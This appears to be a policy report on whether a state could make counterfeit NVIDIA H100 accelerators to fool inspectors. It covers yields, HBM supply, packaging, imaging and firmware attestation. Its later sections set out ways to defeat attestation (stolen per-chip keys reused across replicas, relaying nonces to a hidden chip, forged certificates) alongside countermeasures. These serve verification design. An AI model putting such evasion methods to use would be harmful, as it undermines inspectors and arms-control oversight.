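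A convincing copy has to measure 814 square millimetres, not just fit under 858, because an X-ray shows the outline of the die. On the same assumption, that means removing about 51 multiprocessors and keeping 93, or 70 percent of the number in a genuine H100, with no spares to cover defects. The chip would be a respectable accelerator, but it would need a much higher clock speed to match the original, and anyone who photographed the die would see that blocks were missing.

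Splitting the design into two dies of about 500 square millimetres each would keep all the units. Huawei already builds its larger Ascend accelerators from two dies, so the technique is available. Engineers would have to add a fast connection between the halves, which would change how long data takes to cross the chip. The replica would also fail the X-ray, because it would have two dies and the H100 has one large die.

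A state could also give up on copying and put a different, smaller design under the lid. The question would then be whether this stand-in performs well enough, rather than whether the process is dense enough. The last option is to wait for a denser process. STEEL's N+4 is a projection, and the team expects it to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3 because several more layers would need quadrupling. If it reached 138 million transistors per square millimetre, an H100 copy would fit in its original outline. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 for its Ascend 970, due in late 2028. A copying project that takes four or five years could therefore plan for N+4, though it would risk years of work on a process that doesn't exist yet. The reticle limit is better thought of as an obstacle for this decade than as a permanent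 one.

### How many of the dies would work

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer. If a die has area A and the process leaves D defects per unit area, the expected number of defects on the die is A × D, and the share of dies with none is

Y = exp(−A × D).

A die the size of the H100's has an area A of 8.14 square centimetres. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 63 complete dies of that size.

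| Defects per square cm | Dies with no defect | Good dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer if defects in half the area are repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 28 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5 | 19 |

The last column shows how much the spare multiprocessors help. If the multiprocessors cover half the die and any twelve can be switched off, a defect among them hardly ever ruins the chip, and only the other half has to be perfect. A copier who had already thrown out the spares to save space would be stuck with the smaller numbers. (Real designs also repair their on-chip memory with spare rows, so even a genuine H100 does somewhat better than the last column suggests at a given defect rate.)

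The model is too favorable to a new process in one respect, because it leaves out systematic faults. These faults, such as a cut that is always slightly off in one corner of the exposure field, can ruin the same part of every die. Multi-patterning makes these faults more likely.

SMIC doesn't publish its defect rates, and the yield figures in the press are second-hand. The best known is from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had risen from 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, with a target of 60. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) and Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* both summarise the report, and the latter identifies the chip as the Ascend 910C and the process as N+2. Epoch AI gives the area of that chip's logic dies as about 665 square millimetres. By the formula,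 a 40 percent yield at this size implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and 20 percent implies about 0.24. At those defect densities, a die as large as the H100's would yield 33 percent or 14 percent, or roughly 21 or 9 good dies a wafer.

That conversion is uncertain for two reasons. First, nobody outside knows whether the figure counts only flawless dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* guesses that the earlier 20 percent figure did, and that many of the other dies went into slower versions of the product after Huawei disabled the faulty parts. If so, SMIC's usable yield was higher than 20 percent. Second, TSMC made many of the 910C's logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls. A yield for the 910C might therefore combine results from both manufacturers.

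For SMIC's denser process the published figures are further apart, and worse sourced.

- The American Enterprise Institute report cites an estimate that yields on SMIC's 5 nm-class process are as low as 20 percent, and that it costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent.
- SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a forum copy of a Korean press report, gives an expected yield of about 30 percent and a price about 50 percent higher than TSMC's.
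- Sohail, in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, reports a tipster's claim from 2025, which other people disputed at the time.

None of the reports gives the die size behind its yield figure, so applying those figures to an H100-sized die requires an assumption. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres. If the tipster meant a chip of that size, a 60 to 70 percent yield would correspond to 0.25 to 0.37 defects per square centimetre, and 5 to 13 percent of H100-sized dies would be good. A copy might then be difficult but feasible. If the 20 percent figure also describes phone chips, the formula gives about one good H100-sized die in 10,000, which would make a copy hopeless.

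Two pieces of indirect evidence favour the middle of this range. First, Huawei cut its logic dies to around 400 square millimetres when it moved to N+3, which Epoch AI attributes to yield. It planned to ship these dies in the hundreds of thousands, but if the 20 percent figure described phone chips, only about one in a hundred would work, and no company would plan a product on that basis. Second, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) treats smaller dies and advanced packaging as the route to reasonable yields at SMIC. But Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expects N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its finely spaced metal. A defect rate of 0.2 to 0.3 on N+3 seems a reasonable working guess, though here it is applied to a die twice the size of any that Huawei has chosen to make on that process.

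Even a yield of five good dies per wafer wouldn't stop a state that wanted a modest number of replicas. At that yield, 1,000 good dies would take about 200 wafers, and at 12 per wafer they would take about 80. If a finished N+3 wafer costs $25,000, which is a guess based on TSMC's prices and SMIC's reported premium, a good die comes to between $2,000 and $5,000, compared with $31,000 for a genuine H100. Poor yield would mostly delay the state, because engineers debugging a new design need working dies to learn from and would get only a few from each batch.

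### Why the same circuit runs slower or hotter

Even if the state managed to fit the design onto N+3, the copy wouldn't behave like an H100, because the process affects speed and power as well as area.

Most of the power a chip uses goes into charging and discharging its wires and transistors. This power is proportional to their capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), the clock frequency and the square of the voltage. A circuit with a fifth more area has wires about 10 percent longer, so each signal has more capacitance to charge and further to travel. The wires in the lowest layers are no thicker to compensate, so the extra length adds resistance. Transistors with only two fins also push less current into the wires. Engineers therefore have to raise the voltage, and with it the power, to reach the original clock speed, or accept a lower one.

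TSMC advertised N5 as about 15 percent faster than its first 7 nm process at the same power, or as using about 30 percent less power at the same speed. If N+3 performs like a good 7 nm process, an N+3 copy would run about 13 percent slower than an H100 within the same power budget. To match the H100's speed, the computing die would draw about 40 percent more power. If that die accounts for 500 of the H100's 700 watts, the whole module would need over 900 watts, more than the H100's regulators and heat sinks have to handle.

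It's hard to check this against measurements, because nobody has made the same chip on both processes. The nearest comparison is between a phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and a laptop chip, Apple's M1 from 2020, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process. According to the STEEL Team and colleagues, the Kirin's fastest core draws about 4.5 watts, and the M1's core is 57 percent faster on whole-number arithmetic at similar power. Part of that gap comes from Apple's design, because the M1 does 35 percent more work per clock cycle. The rest, around 16 percent, comes from clock speed and is close to TSMC's own figure for the difference between processes.

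The Kirin's fastest core runs at up to 2.75 GHz, well above the H100's roughly 2 GHz, so N+3 transistors can switch quickly enough. The difficulty is running hundreds of square millimetres of them at that speed without overheating. STEEL also found that the Kirin's middle and smallest cores couldn't hold their rated top frequencies, and suggests heat, power or stability limits as the cause. Engineers copying an H100 would have the same trouble on a much larger scale.

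### What a cross-section reveals

The dimensions of a chip's features inevitably reflect the fab that made it, and a laboratory can measure them in a cross-section, a thin slice of the die seen from the side. This is far cheaper than imaging every layer because the slice needs only a few micrometres of silicon, but it still destroys the chip.

Gate pitch is probably the easiest feature to check. Gates sit in long, regular rows, so a technician can measure across many of them and divide. A hundred gates span about 5.7 micrometres on N+3 and 5.1 on TSMC's 5 nm process, an easily noticed difference. The tightest metal pitch provides a second, independent check, at 32.5 nm on N+3 and about 28 nm on TSMC's process. An inspector with one undisputed H100 can compare a slice of it directly with a slice of the suspect chip, without relying on published figures.

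Other features point to how the fab printed the chip. STEEL found that the narrow wires in N+3's lowest layer alternate in width between 21.5 and 24 nm, as wires tend to after two rounds of the film-and-etch method. Their trenches taper more towards the bottom than those in the layers above. The gaps between neighbouring pairs of fins alternate between 78 and 88 nm, from which STEEL deduced that SMIC starts with guide lines 128 nm apart and quadruples them. N+3's fins are also taller and thinner than N6's, with a height about 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times for N6's.

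On their own, signs of repeated exposure are weaker evidence than pitch. TSMC also multi-patterns some layers of its advanced processes, and STEEL does not identify from its slices which of N6's layers TSMC printed with EUV. Inspectors who relied on uneven line widths alone could accuse an honest state.

Commercial laboratories have already done something close to the inspector's job. TechInsights identified the N+3 process from measurements when outsiders couldn't tell from the phone which process had been used. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C found that TSMC had made its logic dies, which Huawei had no reason to advertise. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further and reconstructs the full set of masks. So a copy made by SMIC would be recognisable once someone cut it open, however faithful its circuits were.

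A cross-section identifies a process, but more than one factory may run it. The STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so inspectors who found an N+3 die couldn't be sure which plant to visit. Processes can also resemble each other. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats the view that N+2 is a close copy of TSMC's N7. That wouldn't help to fake an H100, because TSMC doesn't make it on N7, but it could confuse the inspection of older accelerators.

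The bigger gap is that a die can be made on the right process and still have the wrong design. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei got TSMC to make one of its server processors on the 5 nm node, despite the sanctions. A replica built around such a die would have the correct gate and metal pitches. To detect it, inspectors would have to notice that the die was the wrong size or look at its circuits from above.

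### Chinese EUV work in late 2026

A domestic EUV machine would let SMIC print fine layers in one pass and could make a die like the H100's feasible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a working prototype, which engineers, including former ASML staff, had built partly from components of older ASML machines. According to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the report, the team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A copy of the report on the forum SemiWiki names precision optics, which Western suppliers make for ASML, as a major remaining obstacle.

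News since then has mostly concerned light sources, which are only one part of the machine. In autumn 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype source with an output of just over 15 watts and said it needed three to five years to bring the technology to market. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the 125 to 150 watts of the sources in ASML's early NXE:3400 machines, which still fell far short of what mass production needs. The company displayed its source without switching it on, so all the performance figures for it are the company's own. They also probably measure the light where it is created, before some is lost at the mirrors that collect it.

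In November another firm, EUVIC Optics, raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million), a small sum in an industry where a single EUV machine costs at least $150 million. Its founder says the company has built China's first engineering prototype of a laser-driven EUV source, and that the prototype is already good enough for finding defects in chips and developing light-sensitive coatings. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian news article about the deal, says a production lithography machine is still a long way off.

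Outside experts doubt the schedule. Those consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) don't expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. He remembers a similar fuss a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine, and says he hasn't heard of anyone using it in mass production. Epoch AI also expects no domestic EUV machine before 2030.

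These forecasts are about commercial production, and a replica project has different needs. A weak light source slows the machine, but that matters little when the project needs only 80 or 200 wafers. It would still need optics and alignment good enough to print a working die, and as of late 2026 nobody has reported a chip from a Chinese EUV machine.

Domestic DUV machines are closer to use. If they prove reliable, SMIC could keep N+3 running without ASML's help, but they wouldn't make the process any denser. ASML's scanners need specialist maintenance about every six months, and the American Enterprise Institute report urges Washington to get allied governments to cut off that maintenance. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). TrendForce (2026) reports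 that one maker, Yuliangsheng, planned to build 12 by the end of the year. SMIC and Huawei are testing its machine on chips simpler than AI accelerators while engineers refine it.

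## Obtaining the memory and assembling the package

A state with working computing dies still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to put beside them and a factory that can join the two. The memory is probably harder to get. Chinese firms have assembled hundreds of thousands of accelerator packages, but largely with South Korean memory. US rules have barred sales of advanced HBM to China since December 2024.

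### How HBM is made

HBM starts as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. The manufacturer etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper, which will carry data and power between layers. It then glues each wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back to expose the copper, leaving the wafer about 50 micrometres thick, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. After cutting the wafers into dies, it stacks the dies and joins each one to the next with thousands of tiny solder bumps. A base die at the bottom of the stack passes signals between the memory and the processor.

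One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, list cracked dies, warping, heat stress and faulty bonds among the usual problems. To model the output of CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, they assume that 35 percent of its memory dies for eight-layer HBM3 are good and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25 percent. If all the assembly losses came from stacking, each layer would succeed about 96 percent of the time. At that rate, only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive, so the eight-layer stacks in the H100 would be easier for a replica builder to make.

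### What the H100 needs

Each of the H100's 16 GB stacks has eight layers and 1,024 data lines. NVIDIA's current figure of 3.35 TB per second for the module comes to 670 GB per second for each stack, or about 5.2 billion bits per second on each line. The HBM3 standard allows up to 6.4 billion. The previous generation, HBM2E, reaches only 3.2 to 3.6 billion, so a replica that used it would fail a test of memory bandwidth no matter how good its computing die was.

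HBM3E, the faster successor to HBM3, could work. SK Hynix, the South Korean company that supplied most of the H100's memory, has said that HBM3E fits systems designed for HBM3. An eight-layer HBM3E stack usually holds 24 GB, so the replica would have to hide a third of its memory. Manufacturers use thinner dies to keep twelve-layer stacks about as tall as eight-layer ones, so inspectors would have to count the layers to tell them apart.

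### Memory made in China

CXMT has sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and, more recently, HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (October 2026) cites two unnamed people who put the HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. That is a disadvantage for companies competing with NVIDIA's latest accelerators, but an H100 replica doesn't need anything faster than HBM3.

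Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. A thousand replicas would need 5,000 stacks, or 40,000 good memory dies. If a wafer holds about 500 dies (a guess based on the size of a stack) and a quarter of them end up in working stacks, the state would need about 320 wafers, or around 1 percent of CXMT's projected monthly HBM capacity at the end of 2026.

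The other domestic candidate is XMC, a chip maker in Wuhan. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says XMC has been building a 3,000-wafer-a-month HBM line since early 2024, but that nobody has confirmed any production.

### Stockpiled memory

Chinese firms bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US rules took effect, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, shipping 7 million in the month between the announcement of the rules and the compliance date. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry sources who said Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year, mostly from Samsung.

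Huawei has since used much of it. Epoch AI estimates that the memory left at the start of 2026 was enough for about 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, or at least 3.4 million stacks at eight per 910C. It expects Huawei to use up the rest during 2026.

These stacks have the right layer count and capacity for a replica, at eight layers and 16 GB each, but most are HBM2E, which is too slow for the H100 module. The Ascend 910C gets 3.2 TB per second from eight stacks, so five would provide 2 TB per second, about 60 percent of what the module needs. They would suit the plug-in version of the H100, which also uses HBM2E and has a bandwidth of 2 TB per second in NVIDIA's 2022 specifications.

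### Smuggled and reused memory

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news site The Information into HBM reaching China illegally. A broker in Shenzhen said a stack of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own memory for its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT. If Huawei can't get enough memory, a replica project would have to compete with it for stacks or have the government's backing to take them.

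Epoch AI estimates HBM smuggling in 2026 at 320,000 stacks of 24 GB, enough for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs. It inferred this from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls the result highly speculative. The calculation assumes a price of $15 per GB, or $360 a stack. That agrees with the broker's price from a year ago, but at $4,000 a stack the same money would buy about a tenth as many stacks.

According to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian summary of the same investigation, brokers also sell surplus stock from cancelled projects and stacks taken from old NVIDIA accelerators, though removal can damage the stacks. Nobody has published an estimate of how many stacks come from this source.

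Old accelerators may be the best source of memory for a replica. An H100 with a dead computing die may still have five good stacks, and so may other NVIDIA products. Taking the memory from working H100s would be pointless, since each would supply only one replica. The H20, a weaker accelerator that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, has six 16 GB stacks of HBM3 running at almost exactly the H100's speed. CSIS reports that NVIDIA shipped about a million of them to China in 2024. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's rated performance, so a state that sacrificed one H20 to hide one H100 would hide far more performance than it gave up. It would have to do this before declaring its H20s, or explain later where they went.

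| Source of HBM | Estimate for 2026 | Whose estimate | Fit for an H100 module |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT and XMC | 960,000 stacks of 24 GB in finished Huawei accelerators | Epoch AI | Doubtful, because Huawei's design may not follow the HBM3 standard |
| Stockpile | At least 3.4 million stacks of 16 GB at the start of the year | Calculated from Epoch AI's figures | Too slow |
| Smuggling | 320,000 stacks of 24 GB | Epoch AI, as a speculative scenario | Probably good |
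| Reuse | No published estimate | | Very good, if the stacks come from HBM3 products |

### How many H100s the domestic supply would equip

Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each. Each 950DT uses four 24 GB stacks, so the supply is about 960,000 stacks. An H100 needs five stacks, so this would equip about 192,000 H100s, each with 120 GB instead of the usual 80 GB. The total capacity would be enough for 288,000 H100s at 80 GB each, but stacks can't be divided.

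Even that holds only if the stacks are of the right type, which is doubtful. The 950DT gets 4 TB per second from its four stacks, or 1 TB per second each, while a standard HBM3 stack reaches at most about 0.8. Huawei calls its memory HiZQ 2.0, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* describes it as proprietary. Wang and colleagues also expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard. If its connections differ from those of HBM3, the H100's memory controllers couldn't use it. Engineers could redesign the controllers in a copy, but they would also have to change the interposer, and a laboratory could see both changes.

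The stacks may not exist in those numbers either. According to Tom's Hardware, no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. Wang and colleagues thought in June 2026 that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3. Epoch AI's model allows for a slow start by assuming five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Even so, 240,000 finished accelerators are hard to reconcile with CXMT only being about to begin limited HBM3E production in late October, unless it had been making a good deal of HBM3 without disclosing it.

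A small project could succeed even if Epoch AI's figure were ten times too high, because 1,000 replicas need only 5,000 stacks. In a larger project, using the memory for replicas would mean giving up computing power. Epoch AI rates the 950DT at about half an H100. If standard and custom stacks came off the same production line at the same cost, the memory for 10,000 replicas could instead go into 12,500 Ascend 950DTs, with the computing power of about 6,300 H100s. The state would give that up to hide 10,000 H100s, losing more than half the gain. Using smuggled or salvaged memory would mean a similar loss wherever Huawei could have used it.

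### Joining the parts

TSMC's CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate") begins with the interposer, which in the H100 is a piece of silicon without transistors, pierced by copper vias. TSMC places the computing dies and memory stacks on a wafer of interposers, melts the solder bumps between them and fills the gaps with resin. It then grinds the underside of the wafer until the vias show, adds larger bumps, cuts the wafer into units and solders each to its substrate.

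The interposer is probably the easiest piece of silicon in the H100 to reproduce. Its wires are somewhat less than a micrometre wide, more than ten times the width of the finest wires on the computing die, so older lithography machines can print them. But the computing die and six memory positions of about 110 square millimetres each take up nearly 1,500 square millimetres, so the fab has to join patterns from more than one exposure. Keeping the package flat is harder, because the silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated. If the package bends as the solder cools, some bumps won't connect.

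China has firms that can do this packaging. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength of China's chip industry and names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. JCET, Tongfu and SJ Semiconductor advertise processes that connect dies side by side, much as CoWoS does. The best evidence of China's ability is Huawei's Ascend 910C, which combines two computing dies with eight HBM stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 610,000 of them by the end of 2025.

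Some packages fail during assembly. The widely repeated figure that about 75 percent of 910Cs survive originated in the CSIS report, which attributes it to unnamed industry sources. That figure describes early 2025, and Epoch AI now assumes 80 percent. An H100 package has seven parts (one computing die, five memory stacks and whatever fills the sixth position), compared with the 910C's ten. If each of the 910C's parts contributed equally to its losses, a 75 percent survival rate would correspond to about 82 percent for the H100. A new production line making a small batch would probably do worse at first.

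A failed package wastes good memory as well as a good die. At $4,000 a stack, an H100's memory costs $20,000, and a good computing die adds the $2,000 to $5,000 estimated earlier. If 75 percent of packages survive assembly, each finished one costs $29,000 to $33,000. That is about the price of a genuine H100, and it excludes the interposer, the board and the design work.

### What inspectors can see without opening the package

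X-rays pass easily through silicon but much less easily through copper and solder, so an image taken from above shows the metal bumps under the computing die, the dense columns of bumps in each memory stack and the larger solder joints below. Inspectors can count the stacks, measure outlines and check the pitch of the bumps, which is in the tens of micrometres. Comparing the image with one of a genuine H100 would reveal most changes to the layout.

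The layers of a stack overlap in an image taken from above, so to count them inspectors have to tilt the package or use a computer to reconstruct its volume from images taken at many angles. An eight-layer stack then shows eight rows of bumps between its dies. The same method can show the vias in the interposer, but the interposer's wires are near or beyond the resolution limit of most laboratory instruments. The sharpest instruments cover only a small area at a time, so inspectors could check samples of the wiring but not all of it.

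Acoustic microscopy uses ultrasound to reveal things that X-rays miss. A technician puts the part in water and scans it with high-frequency sound, which reflects wherever one material meets another. Air gaps reflect nearly all of the sound, so cracks and badly bonded layers stand out. The method can also show a solid block of silicon that contains no metal and is almost invisible to X-rays. The heat sink must come off to expose the package surface, and the sound rarely gets through many layers of a memory stack. An honest state might reasonably refuse to have its modules put in water.

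Both methods help with the sixth memory position. People who have studied the H100 generally say it contains a nonfunctional block that keeps the package flat, but they disagree on whether the block is blank silicon or a disabled memory stack. A disabled stack would still have eight rows of bumps inside it, while blank silicon would have none. NVIDIA may have used both at different times, so inspectors would need reference images from several production batches before treating a difference as evidence of cheating.

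| Substitution | X-ray | Memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Four stacks instead of five | Shows at once | Too little capacity or bandwidth |
| LPDDR, the memory used in phones | Shows at once | Far too slow |
| Blank silicon in all six positions | Shows at once | No memory to test |
| Twelve-layer HBM3 | Shows only when inspectors count the layers | Could pass |
| HBM2E with eight layers | Probably shows in the bump pattern, given a reference image | About 60 percent of the H100's bandwidth |
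| Eight-layer HBM3E of 24 GB | Hard to tell without a detailed comparison | Could pass if the replica hides the extra capacity |

Huawei's Ascend 950PR is a real example of the LPDDR case, though sources disagree about what to call its memory. Epoch AI concluded from a purported photograph that the memory was probably something like LPDDR, because the modules sat too far from the computing dies to be HBM. Tom's Hardware says a card built on the same chip carries 112 GB of HBM. Either way, the arrangement in the photograph is easy to tell apart from an H100's, and the 950PR's memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second is less than half the H100's.

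Imaging is much less effective at catching a genuine NVIDIA package relabeled as a related product. Analysts report that the H20 uses the same die as the H100, with most of its computing units switched off. An X-ray of an H20 would show the right die outline, bumps and memory type, and only the sixth memory stack might look wrong. Inspectors would have to run an H20 labeled as an H100 to catch it.

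## Firmware, signing keys and chip identity

A relabelled H20 that passes an X-ray would probably fail attestation, because the statement the chip signs includes its model, which a new label on the module doesn't change. A replica made from scratch has to respond to NVIDIA's software as an H100 would and hold a private key that NVIDIA put into one particular H100 at the factory.

### How an H100 starts

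The H100's firmware sits in a memory chip on the module's board, where a skilled operator could change it, but the altered firmware would fail secure boot's signature check. According to the NVIDIA whitepaper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the hardware also blocks changes to the firmware from the time it loads until the next reset.

A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, gives the order of the H100's firmware checks. If the module has a separate security chip on the board, that chip starts first and checks the firmware of a small security processor inside the H100. That processor then checks the same firmware itself, using code fixed in the silicon. Control then passes to the processor that manages the rest of the chip.

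Secure boot stops the operator of a genuine H100 from running altered firmware, but a state that makes its own silicon can leave out the signature check. Its replica could then run altered firmware and report that it was running NVIDIA's. Whether inspectors would believe the report depends on the key used to sign it.

### How attestation works

Nertney describes the process, which comes down to six steps.

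1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA gives each chip its own pair of 384-bit keys. It burns the private key into the chip's fuses, keeps the public key, and destroys every other copy of the private one.
2. NVIDIA issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a chip it made. NVIDIA's own root key, at the top of a short chain of certificates, guarantees the signature.
3. At each full reset, the chip generates a second key, the attestation key, and uses its permanent key to certify it.
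4. The inspector's computer sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number of at least 128 bits.
5. The chip puts the nonce into a report along with measurements of its firmware and hardware configuration, then signs the report with the attestation key.
6. The inspector's computer follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root, confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them, and checks the signature. It also compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that model and driver version.

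Without the nonce, a state could record one answer from a genuine H100 and play it back at every inspection. The chance that a recorded answer fits a new 128-bit nonce is about one in 3 × 10^38. Calculating the private key from the public one is also infeasible, since the best known method for ordinary computers takes around 2^192 steps.

The register of declared chips should therefore include each chip's public key as well as its serial number. Compiling the list would be simple, because every H100 contains an identifier for looking up its certificate.

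Attesting every chip in a data centre would interrupt its work, but the cost is too small to justify attesting only a sample. Nertney describes attestation as part of setting up a protected session, and turning on protected mode requires a reset that wipes the accelerator's memory. If 10,000 chips were each out of use for ten minutes, the operator would lose about 1,700 chip-hours, worth roughly $3,300 at a guessed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

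The practical arrangements may cause more trouble. NVIDIA runs an online service that does the checking in step 6, but using it in China would mean sending reports on every declared chip to an American company. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA also lets users check reports offline, though an isolated computer's list of revoked certificates can go out of date.

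A failed attestation check doesn't prove cheating. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to retry after a nonce mismatch, with a different driver if necessary, and attributes some certificate failures to a missing file. Inspectors should repeat a failed check on their own equipment before accusing anyone.

### Running NVIDIA's software

Inspectors communicate with an accelerator through its driver, the program on the server that controls it. The driver reads and writes thousands of registers (small storage locations with fixed addresses and meanings) and sends commands to particular engines in the chip. Programs for the H100 reach the chip as machine code that only NVIDIA's arithmetic units can run.

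A state that controlled the server could avoid most of this by altering the driver so that the screen showed an H100 even if the slot held a shell. Inspectors should therefore connect the suspect module to their own server, running an unmodified driver.

With that precaution, a shell would fail within seconds unless its builders had prepared responses to every driver query. A stand-in would need a translation layer that imitates an H100's registers and engines and converts H100 machine code into instructions for a different processor. NVIDIA has published part of its driver's source code, which would help. Translating well-known operations, such as matrix multiplication, seems feasible because the stand-in could recognise them and run its own version.

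Arbitrary code is much harder to translate quickly. One specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an AI chip would take around 10,000 times as long as running the same code on the real chip. At that rate, a program that takes an H100 one second would take a stand-in nearly three hours. If inspectors wrote their own low-level test code, the state would struggle to prepare translations in advance.

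A faithful copy would run the same machine code as the original, but it might not be able to use NVIDIA's firmware unchanged. If SMIC made it on N+3, its memory circuits would be new and it would need different voltages, so engineers would have to alter the firmware that controls them. NVIDIA's signature wouldn't match the altered version, so the copy would have to skip the signature check.

The firmware may also be encrypted. Nertney says NVIDIA introduced firmware encryption with an earlier accelerator, the T4, to make it harder for attackers to search for weaknesses. If the H100's firmware is encrypted too, the state would need the secret that decrypts it. That secret is presumably the same in every H100, so the state would have to find it only once.

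### Why copying the circuit doesn't copy the key

Reverse engineering recovers the design that all H100s share, but each chip has a different private key. If SMIC made 1,000 perfect copies, their fuses would be blank. The state could write its own keys into them, but NVIDIA would not have certified those keys, so every copy would fail step 6. Dismantling fifty H100s would yield at most fifty keys, and only if the engineers could read the fuses.

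The state therefore has to take identities from genuine chips, borrow them, or get them from the issuer.

**Taking the key from the chip being replaced.** The state would extract the private key from an H100, put it in the replica, and move the H100 to its secret site. This makes sense only if the H100 still works after the extraction. If the state recovered every key but ruined a third of the chips, replacing 1,000 H100s would give it about 670 working ones to hide.

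An extraction might leave opened packages and replaced solder on the hidden chips, but inspectors don't see those chips. The inspectors' best evidence would be a duplicate identity. If a hidden H100 later turned up in a smuggling case or a raid, its key would match one that was supposedly in a declared rack.

The state might put each stolen key in several replicas so that it has to steal fewer. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, 1,000 of which are replicas, and inspectors attest a random sample of 100. If all the replicas shared one key, the sample would contain about ten of them and would almost certainly expose the fraud. But if the state used 100 stolen keys ten times each, the sample would include a repeated key only about one time in three. Attesting every chip would find every duplicate, which is another reason to do so.

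A replica without a signing key could relay the inspector's nonce to the genuine H100 at the hidden site and return the H100's signed answer. Nobody would have to open the H100 or extract its key.

Relaying takes time, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A relay to a site 500 km away would add at least 5 milliseconds to the round trip. Transformer describes proposals to locate exported chips using the same principle. A trusted server at a known place would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signed request. Companies already use the technique commercially, and researchers have demonstrated it on H100s. But a relay to a building 1 km away would add only about 10 microseconds, which normal variation in signing times could easily hide.

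It would be simpler to stop the replica from communicating at all. Inspectors could unplug the module from the data centre's network, connect it to their own server, and put both in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. If the operator refused, inspectors could instead look for unexplained network traffic during the check.

The protected session also makes relaying more difficult. At the start, the inspector's server and the chip agree on a shared encryption key. In a relay, the hidden H100 would hold that key and the replica couldn't read the data. If inspectors sent a large test program through the session, the replica would have to forward all of it, and the hidden H100 would have to run it. Nertney puts the speed of this encrypted link at about 4 GB per second, so the state would need a connection of about 32 gigabits per second for every replica under test. The hidden chips would also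 have to be switched on and connected to the declared site whenever inspectors might arrive.

A state that stole NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys, or recruited someone able to use them, could certify as many replicas as it liked. This would require one success rather than the thousand needed for key extraction, and it wouldn't damage any chips.

The forged certificates would pass every step of attestation, but they wouldn't match NVIDIA's records of the chips it had made and sold. To find them, inspectors would need a complete list of public keys from NVIDIA, ideally a copy fixed before the agreement took effect. NVIDIA could also revoke forgeries once someone had identified them, because it runs a service, described in its *API Documentation*, that gives the current status of any device's certificate.

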